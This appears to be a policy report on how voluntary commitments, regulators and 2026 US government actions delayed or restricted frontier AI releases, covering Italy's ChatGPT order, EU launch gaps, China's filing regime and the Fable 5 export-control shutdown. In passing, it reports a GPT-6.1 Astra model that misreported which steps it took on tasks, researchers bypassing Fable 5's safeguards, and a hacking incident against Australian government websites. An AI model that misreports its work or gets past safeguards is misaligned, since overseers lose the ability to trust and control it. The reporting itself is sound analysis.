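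It is still hard to say that the four companies have broken the Seoul commitment. Signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons, and each company sets its own threshold, so it can stay within the commitment by moving the threshold. Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments that became weaker between versions of a framework without a clear justification. A company that weakens its commitments this way falls short of its promise to publish its reasons, even if it never releases a model above its threshold.

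The index has its own weaknesses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the panel share its concerns. The experts chose how to weight the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a grade back to its evidence as they can with a list of yes-or-no answers. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and all four received an F or a D-, which may partly reflect their missing responses.

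Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because the businesses that use such models decide which safety controls to build in. This is a reasonable point about controls after release but a weaker one about testing, because nobody can recall a downloaded model, so the developer needs to find serious problems before releasing it. The index also advises Mistral and Z.ai, as Zhipu is now called, to publish full safety frameworks, more than a year after both were supposed to. Mistral may have an unpublished one, since it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give a framework to the AI Office.

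### What governments could see before a release

Testing by a government body is a better check than a company's own report, but it too has depended on the companies' consent. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements allowed the government to examine each company's important new models before and after launch, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

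Wang and colleagues gave only two of the sixteen White House signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, the point for sharing information with the government. The others had all joined a consortium run by the institute, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to share confidential information.

"Access before release" is also a vague term, since it could mean two months with a finished model or two days with an earlier version. Officials who receive a model late can still find a flaw, but the company may already have announced the launch. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 is more specific, giving the government up to 30 days.

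### The White House Accord of September 2026

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, although Microsoft had joined the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

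Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, including in hacking and in biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from getting into computer systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
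- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

Press reports on the original document mention no dates, but officials and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. CNA, a Singapore news outlet, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

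These arrangements provide firmer checks than the White House commitments of 2023, which Wang and colleagues criticised for creating no way to monitor what companies did. Using an outside auditor partly addresses that criticism. MySpace accepted a similar check in its 2008 agreement, but state attorneys general had to approve the examiner, whereas the AI companies hire their own auditors, who report to the companies' boards.

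The accord sets weaker conditions for releasing a model than the Seoul commitments did. Its reported terms set no level of risk above which a company must hold a model back, and they do not require an audit to finish before a launch. The auditor judges whether a company's controls work, not whether a particular model is ready. The accord could still delay a release indirectly. If an auditor told the board committee that the tests for hacking ability were unreliable, the directors might insist on better ones before the next launch, and they would find it awkward to explain later why they had not. But the decision would be the company's. A signatory could launch a new frontier model on 15 January 2027, with its auditor only just hired and its minimum standards still unfinished, without missing any agreed deadline.

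## Places where regulators moved a release date before 2026

Before 2026, most of the regulators outside China that clearly changed when people could use an AI product were data protection authorities, and they used laws that did not mention chatbots. The main law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 to govern how organisations use information about people. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms, probably delayed some products too, although the evidence comes mainly from companies. In China, the internet regulator began screening chatbots before public release in August 2023.

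### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that it could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. On 30 March the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used emergency powers under the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

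The leak prompted the order, but the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) gives four other reasons. OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, and it had no evident legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT gave out false information about people. Nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

The order applied to data rather than to ChatGPT itself, but ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types. OpenAI therefore blocked access for users in Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law. The Decoder (2023) reported that Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

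OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, and the authority agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI met the first seven. OpenAI had until 30 April to do the following:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on people's data, and show it to users before they signed up;
- let people object to that use, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
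- let people correct false statements about themselves, or have them erased if correction was impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask every user in Italy for their age.

The other two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. On 28 April OpenAI told the authority that it had met the first seven, and ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported the service's return the same day.

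Italy is the clearest case outside China of a regulator interrupting access to a model. Access to ChatGPT ended there just after an order, continued elsewhere, and returned when OpenAI met written conditions. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to leave Italy for four weeks. But the conditions called for web pages, forms and a question about age, which OpenAI could provide without changing the model. OpenAI told the authority that it was still looking for a way to correct false statements, and offered a form for objections and erasure in the meantime.

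The Garante took much longer to decide the harder legal questions. In November 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT returned to Italy, it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

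The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had imposed it. Under the GDPR, a company with a single base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is based. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in Ireland in February 2024, so the judge held that the Garante should have passed its unfinished case to Ireland. The judge upheld only the complaint about jurisdiction and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision.

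OpenAI had not asked the court to annul the 2023 order. That emergency order took the product off the market for four weeks, but the full investigation that followed ended without an enforceable penalty. National authorities can still take urgent measures against companies based in another EU country, but the GDPR limits these to three months.

### Late arrivals in the EU

Each of the six products below launched in the EU later than in its first market. No authority formally ordered any of the companies to wait. The table includes Threads, Meta's text-based social network, for comparison.

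| Product | Release elsewhere | EU release | Gap | Law linked to the delay, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 days | GDPR, by the Irish regulator |
| Threads | 5 July 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 162 days | DMA, by commentators on Meta's explanation |
| Meta AI, a chatbot | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 540 days | GDPR, by Meta |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 28 days | AI Act, by outside commentators |
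| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | DMA, by Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days | European rules in general, by commentators |

Vera Jourová, a European commissioner who led work on the GDPR, thought such gaps were acceptable. She told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that companies might launch a month or two, or half a year, later in Europe because "we want to be sure" that innovations do people good. Every gap in the table except Meta AI's is half a year or less.

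The best evidence of a regulator's involvement concerns Google's Bard. In May 2023 Google extended Bard to more than 180 countries, none of them in the EU, 9to5Google reported. In June Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main EU privacy regulator, that it would launch Bard in the EU that week. Graham Doyle, the deputy commissioner, said publicly that his office had seen neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment, according to Silicon Republic. The GDPR requires companies to complete such an assessment before high-risk processing. Gizmodo quoted a statement in which Doyle said Bard "will not now launch this week".

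Google launched Bard in the EU a month later. The Irish regulator said the company had first made changes, particularly to transparency and user controls, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Only that last month of delay can confidently be attributed to the regulator. Google may have spent the earlier three months preparing for European privacy law or translating. *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) announced new languages along with the new countries.

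Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged after leaving the EU. On 15 June, in the same week as the Irish statement, the British regulator, the ICO (2023), asked Google for Bard's impact assessments. By then people in Britain had been using Bard for nearly three months. The Irish regulator asked for the same document under much the same law, but it had been told of the launch while it could still affect it.

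In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in Europe. Meta agreed. The regulator had not asked it to delay its chatbot, Meta AI, but Meta said it could not launch the chatbot in Europe because it would be second-rate without local data. In March 2025 Meta launched a text-only version there that it said it had not trained on European users' data, so the request to pause training had not made a launch impossible.

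In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its coming downloadable models that could process images, because European regulation was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU, though they may use products that others build with it. No regulator had publicly demanded that Meta withhold the models.

In June 2024, Apple announced that three features, including its Apple Intelligence tools, would reach the EU late because of uncertainty over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), DW reported. The DMA requires the companies it covers to let rivals' products work with features of their operating systems, and Apple said this could compromise users' security. The European Commission had not told Apple to delay any of them. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the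 features would harm competition.

The Mac release is the best evidence for Apple's account that the DMA delayed Apple Intelligence on the iPhone. The Commission had applied the DMA to the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. From October 2024, people in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in American English on a Mac, while iPhone owners waited five more months. Language and weak demand cannot easily explain a difference between two devices in the same country. But the DMA allowed Apple to launch on the iPhone and open the features to rivals, so Apple chose to respond to the law by delaying.

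Meta also released Threads later in the EU than in about 100 other countries, including Britain. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, blamed the difficulty of complying with laws that would take effect in 2024. Most commentators took him to mean the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts combining personal data from several large services without consent. Threads relied on people's Instagram accounts. The British launch supports that reading, because Britain had similar privacy law but no DMA. When Threads reached the EU in December 2023, people could browse it without a profile. Meta was preparing for duties under the DMA that did not apply to it until March 2024.

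The EU delays for Threads and Apple Intelligence differed by only eight days. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that whether a product used AI mattered less in Europe than who owned it and what data or devices it relied on.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and leave out research and internal use. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also go through an assessment and a filing, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains. In practice that takes in nearly every public chatbot. The process has three steps:

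1. *Security assessment.* The developer checks its training data and tests what the model says.
2. *Filing.* The developer submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials can test the model themselves before the national office decides whether to list it.
3. *Public launch.* Once the CAC has listed the service, the developer can open it to everyone.

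The company must also file the service's algorithms separately with the central CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination a "dual filing" requirement. A company that builds an app on a model already on the list only has to register the app with its local regulator.

Chinese regulators have treated the new filing for public chatbots as permission to launch. Under the country's older algorithm rules, a company files within ten working days after its service starts. The new filing is therefore at step 4 of the scale, a condition to meet before release, and is closer to a licence than the EU's AI Act is.

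The assessment mainly screens what a model says. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", a category that includes subversion, threats to national unity, terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. The developer must put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer, such as ordinary questions about Chinese history and culture.

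A model could pass all these tests and still help a skilled attacker break into computers. The 31 risks also do not include helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control, the dangers governments discussed at Bletchley Park. China had the strictest early condition on release, but mostly for purposes other than preventing these dangers.

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but at first admitted users only by invitation. It opened the service to the public on 31 August, 168 days later and just over two weeks after the Measures took effect. Several rivals, including Baichuan, SenseTime and Zhipu, opened theirs the same day. Companies with different development schedules are unlikely to have chosen the same date by chance, so official clearance very probably set it. The rules may not account for the whole delay, because Baidu was also improving the model and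 may have been short of computing power.

The list has grown quickly. The CAC had registered 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 by the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert records another 120 over the next four months, for a total of 868 by the end of April 2026. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) notes that Ernie Bot and DeepSeek are both on the list.

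These figures show that many companies get through the process, but not how long they wait. The CAC publishes a list of successful filings but not of refusals. Politics may also affect the wait. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that AI features Apple had developed with Alibaba were stuck at the CAC during the trade dispute with the United States.

### Old laws or AI rules

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in June 2026, has the broadest evidence on the causes of European delays. John Lidiard and his colleagues collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each release in the EU and Britain with the American one, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

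According to the study's summary, companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. Meta did so most often, with about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in Britain. The summary gives no average delay, but it highlights Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which reached EU users of the web app 71 days late in 2024, while it was the highest-performing model available. European software developers could build on the model from the first day.

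The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases, and the researchers tentatively attribute 56 of them, or 82 percent, mainly to regulation. The percentages above come to about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in Britain, so a model held back from both probably counts twice. Data protection was the main legal barrier, especially where companies trained on personal data. Models that handled images, sound or video met more obstacles than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had caused a delay.

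Cases outside Europe also involved privacy law. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts, and Meta switched off its generative AI tools there in response. Meta AI became available in Brazil that October. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and resumed them 72 days later.

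The evidence on competition law is weaker. Companies often name the DMA as the main reason for late launches in Europe, according to Euronews (2025), but the data on 375 releases did not support this. One reason may be that the dataset leaves out Apple, and Threads is not a language model. The claim that competition law delayed products before 2026 therefore rests on a few cases, and in most of them the explanation came from the companies themselves.

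The late EU release of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode is the best-known delay attributed to AI rules, but the attribution is doubtful. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, links the delay to the AI Act, which restricts software that infers emotions from people's voices. The ban covers workplaces and schools, and it took effect in February 2025, more than three months after the feature reached the EU. OpenAI also initially withheld the feature from Britain and Switzerland, where the Act does not apply. Similarly, Fortune reported in January 2025 that Sora was unavailable in both the EU and Britain. Either a shared privacy law or a decision to release in Europe later could explain Sora's absence.

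Meta's withheld models are a better counterexample. The company complained about European regulation in general, and a developer deciding in 2024 whether to release a model in the EU knew that the AI Act's duties would begin the following year. Fear of those duties could have contributed to Meta's decision, although its more specific complaints concerned privacy. The researchers attributed nine of the 68 delays mainly to causes unrelated to law, such as scarce computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product.

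Before 2026, privacy law caused most of the delays outside China, partly because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not begun for most of that period and could delay a release only if a company acted early. The researchers also found fewer delays over time, and none for public releases in the first five months of 2026, when those duties were already in force. They suggest that companies had become better at complying and that regulators had clarified how privacy law applied to language models.

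### Whose explanations to believe

Most of the known reasons for these delays come from the companies. The researchers worked from public sources, so a misleading company statement could lead them to count a delay as regulatory when it wasn't. This matters most for Meta, whose releases were late most often and which has been one of the loudest critics of European regulation. The report has not been formally peer reviewed.

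Other interested parties make larger claims. ACT, a trade association for app developers that has received much of its funding from Apple, says six in ten small technology firms in the EU and Britain face delayed access to frontier models. This is compatible with the 11 percent figure, because one late model can affect thousands of firms. But the firms were reporting their own experience, and nobody checked it against release dates. Consumer and civil society groups reply that safety and privacy are worth a wait (Jackson, 2025, *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*). In defending the delays, they largely accept that the rules caused them.

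There are also few cases. The 375 releases come from four companies, and the count gives a minor update the same weight as a new flagship model. Using the American date as the baseline also makes a company look delayed everywhere else when it simply launched in its home market first.

Some companies gave no reason for leaving the EU out of a launch. Google's Gemini app launched in 150 countries, none of them in the EU, according to Xataka On's *The EU’s Regulatory Obsession Is Creating a World Where AI Will Advance*. The article attributes the gap to EU rules, but translation could also explain it.

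## The US interventions of 2026 in model releases

In June 2026 the US government interrupted or delayed public access to two companies' best models, although Congress had passed no law on model releases. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone for 19 days. OpenAI then held GPT-5.6 back from the general public for 13 days at the White House's request. Some other delays that year were longer, but the companies chose those themselves.

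### From Mythos to the June order

In April Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and had reportedly found some in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Mondaq reports that Anthropic gave access to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies, and to the US government, through the Project Glasswing programme. These partners could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic chose this staged release itself, but people close to the government soon began judging other companies' models against Mythos.

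President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the review of new models should be had delayed it for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models meet it. Because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model qualifies, as it could with a threshold based on computing power, and has to ask the government.

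The government's 30 days with a model come before its release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, and therefore before its public release. If a developer gave officials a finished model on 1 September, the trusted partners could receive it on 1 October. The order does not specify how long they may have it before the public does, so a public release in November would be consistent with the text.

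Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance, but the disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 leaves intact the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary review would miss models if major developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow, and would miss risks if the period was too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets, so it was unclear who would pay for the testing.

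### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Mondaq reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview before the release.

On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. American export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The directive therefore barred access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States.

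The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. The article compares this approach with the "is informed" letters that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to notify individual companies that they now need a licence to export a particular product. The bureau can send such a letter without first writing a rule for the whole industry, and it had already done so with Nvidia over products bound for China.

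A nationality rule led Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide because the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since many foreigners live in the United States. OpenAI had an easier task in Italy in 2023 because it could comply by blocking one country. Mondaq notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can now identify foreign users this way, a similar directive might cut off only them.

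The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous. It says it tested several less capable models, including some from other developers, and found that they could do everything described in the report. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work that the safeguards block as a precaution, and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also says government testers found both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

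That account is detailed and plausible, but it comes from Anthropic, which was explaining why its best product should not have gone offline, and it relies on tests the company ran over the following two weeks. On 12 June officials knew that someone had found a bypass within days of the launch, and that Anthropic itself described the underlying model as better than any other at exploiting software flaws. A short suspension to check the report would have been defensible, but it is harder to say whether the check needed 19 days.

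During those weeks Anthropic trained a new filter. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced several commitments:

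- It will give designated officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff helping the testers.
- It will quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse to the government.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

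These count as voluntary commitments on the five-step scale. But Anthropic had an obvious reason to make them, because it had just lost its best models for 19 days under an order it disputed. It described the commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of work with government testers.

Anthropic also started drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft has four criteria: how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, the bypass in that report would score low on the first two. Neither the companies nor the government had an agreed scale in June.

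Anthropic decided not to challenge the directive in court, so no judge ruled on its objections. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. Its case could still test whether export law covers people who send questions to a model but never receive a copy of it. But the government lifted the directive within three weeks, and American courts often decline to rule on orders no longer in force.

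### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

By 25 June two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed the model with Sam Altman the day before and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

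The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company restricted access at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent officials names and received feedback.

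In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the model, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs. The company objected to government-controlled access as a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending against cyberattacks. It said it had agreed to the controls because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

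OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after saying it had received a green light from the government. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth". Altman did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot judge whether the 13 days made the model safer.

Most of the evidence suggests that the request caused the delay. OpenAI said so at the time, said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, and waited for officials to agree. The model also seems to have been largely ready, since Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes a software executive who had been testing it for months. But Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, and in its announcement the company also cited uncertainty about the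 model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. Without the request, OpenAI might have released the model on 26 June and continued testing, or it might still have delayed the release for part of that time.

The request had no legal force, but when OpenAI agreed to it, a Commerce Department order had kept its main rival's best model offline for two weeks, which probably made refusing look much riskier. Fear of the same treatment cannot explain the whole relationship, because Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before that order.

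### The unpublished framework and GPT-6 Astra

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August, an official confirmed (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The White House said it had no plans to publish the framework.

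Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models (those the developer does not offer for download) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Several agencies would take part instead of a single office.

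Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it makes a delay more likely. A developer can keep improving an early version during the review, but after submitting the final version it may have little to do except wait. Most of its own staff cannot use the model during that time either.

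Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous models before release, since a directive like the one against Fable 5 could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. One practical reason may be that many strong open models come from China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about being in them.

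GPT-6 Astra is the first model whose developer has confirmed a review after the administration completed the framework. Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He called it a "productive process" but did not say how long it took or whether officials had asked for changes. If it started after the 4 August briefing, it took less than 30 days, because by 3 September Altman was speaking of it as finished.

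It is also unclear whether the review delayed Astra, because OpenAI was already delaying it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, on 3 September and began releasing Astra to selected organisations. The government could have done all its testing in those 27 days without delaying the release further.

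The executive order does not require anyone to announce a review, so a lack of news about later models is little evidence that the government did not review them. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, but it is not publicly known whether the government reviewed that model first.

### Delays the companies chose

OpenAI slowed down in August to keep a commitment in its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level. California's SB 53 may also have obliged OpenAI to follow its published framework. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported twelve days later that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

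Anthropic took a different view that month, saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. The two companies were judging different models by different policies, so they could both have been right. Customers and rivals would have found either decision hard to predict.

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken to complete a task, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). This was a product defect as well as a safety problem, since customers have little use for a model that misreports its work.

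OpenAI was also under heavy political pressure at the time. It had just apologised for hacking Australian government websites in June, and said it would continue training only after improving its safeguards. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. No official is reported to have asked OpenAI to cancel the release, so it seems right to count this as the company's choice, but the pressure gave it more reason than usual to avoid another embarrassing launch. A successor soon followed, with the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra coming out on 17 November.

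Anthropic made the broadest decision. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training.

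Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to training. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, so it was accepting a commercial disadvantage in front of new investors. But the announcement also supported Amodei's campaign for regulation that would bind his competitors.

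| Case | What happened to access | Days | Legal force | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners only, from April | No planned public date to measure from | Company's choice | Skill at finding software flaws |
| Claude Fable 5 | Off for everyone, 12 June to 1 July | 19 | Binding order | A reported way around its safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Off for all partners from 12 June; some US organisations approved on 26 June | At least 14 | The same binding order | The same report |
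| GPT-5.6 | Selected partners only, 26 June to 9 July | 13 | Government request | Cyber abilities comparable to Mythos |
| GPT-6 Astra | Development slowed on 7 August; release began on 3 September | Unknown; 27 between those dates | Company's choice, with a voluntary government review | Possible Critical cyber abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release cancelled | Not released | Company's choice | Less honest reports of its own work |
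| Anthropic's next model | Pre-training moved from November to January | About 42, in training | Company's choice | Higher internal safety standards |

Only the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 meets this report's definition of a binding constraint. The request could have delayed GPT-5.6 by at most 13 days. The figures for the companies' own delays are the least certain because they depend on plans that the companies mostly kept private and could have changed for other reasons.

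### Whether these were firsts

Press and legal accounts called several of these events unprecedented. Axios described the GPT-5.6 request as the US government's first pre-launch request that an American AI company restrict a model. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the Fable 5 directive the administration's first order to an AI company to restrict access to a model. Mondaq called the directive the first use of export controls to limit foreign access to frontier models.

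These claims are reasonable for the United States but not true worldwide. Italy's 2023 emergency order interrupted access to ChatGPT for longer than the Fable 5 shutdown lasted. China's rules, in force since August 2023, require official screening of nearly every public chatbot before release, whereas the American request concerned a single release. Google had also postponed Bard's EU launch after the Irish regulator objected.

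The American cases were also new in their reach and their trigger. Italy's order removed a product from one country, while the Commerce Department's directive removed two models from every country, including the United States, even though it did not cover US citizens. The American government was concerned with what a model might help someone do to computer systems, one of the dangers on the agenda at Bletchley Park, rather than with personal data or what a chatbot says.

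### The charge of secret licensing

The administration describes its approach as cooperation. The order calls for working with the private sector and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Axios' source denied that the government was suddenly becoming stricter with GPT-5.6 and said it only wanted companies to have adequate safeguards for models of that power. Nobody has published evidence that officials used the reviews for any other purpose, though relations with Anthropic were already bad. The government had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models.

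Anthropic and OpenAI both accept government review in principle. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had argued two days before the directive that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. He wanted that power to depend on mandatory tests and assessments by third parties. After the shutdown, Anthropic called for a "durable, transparent process" set out in regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers. Altman said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". Both companies can pay for the staff and absorb the delays that a formal process would involve, and critics suspect them of wanting rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

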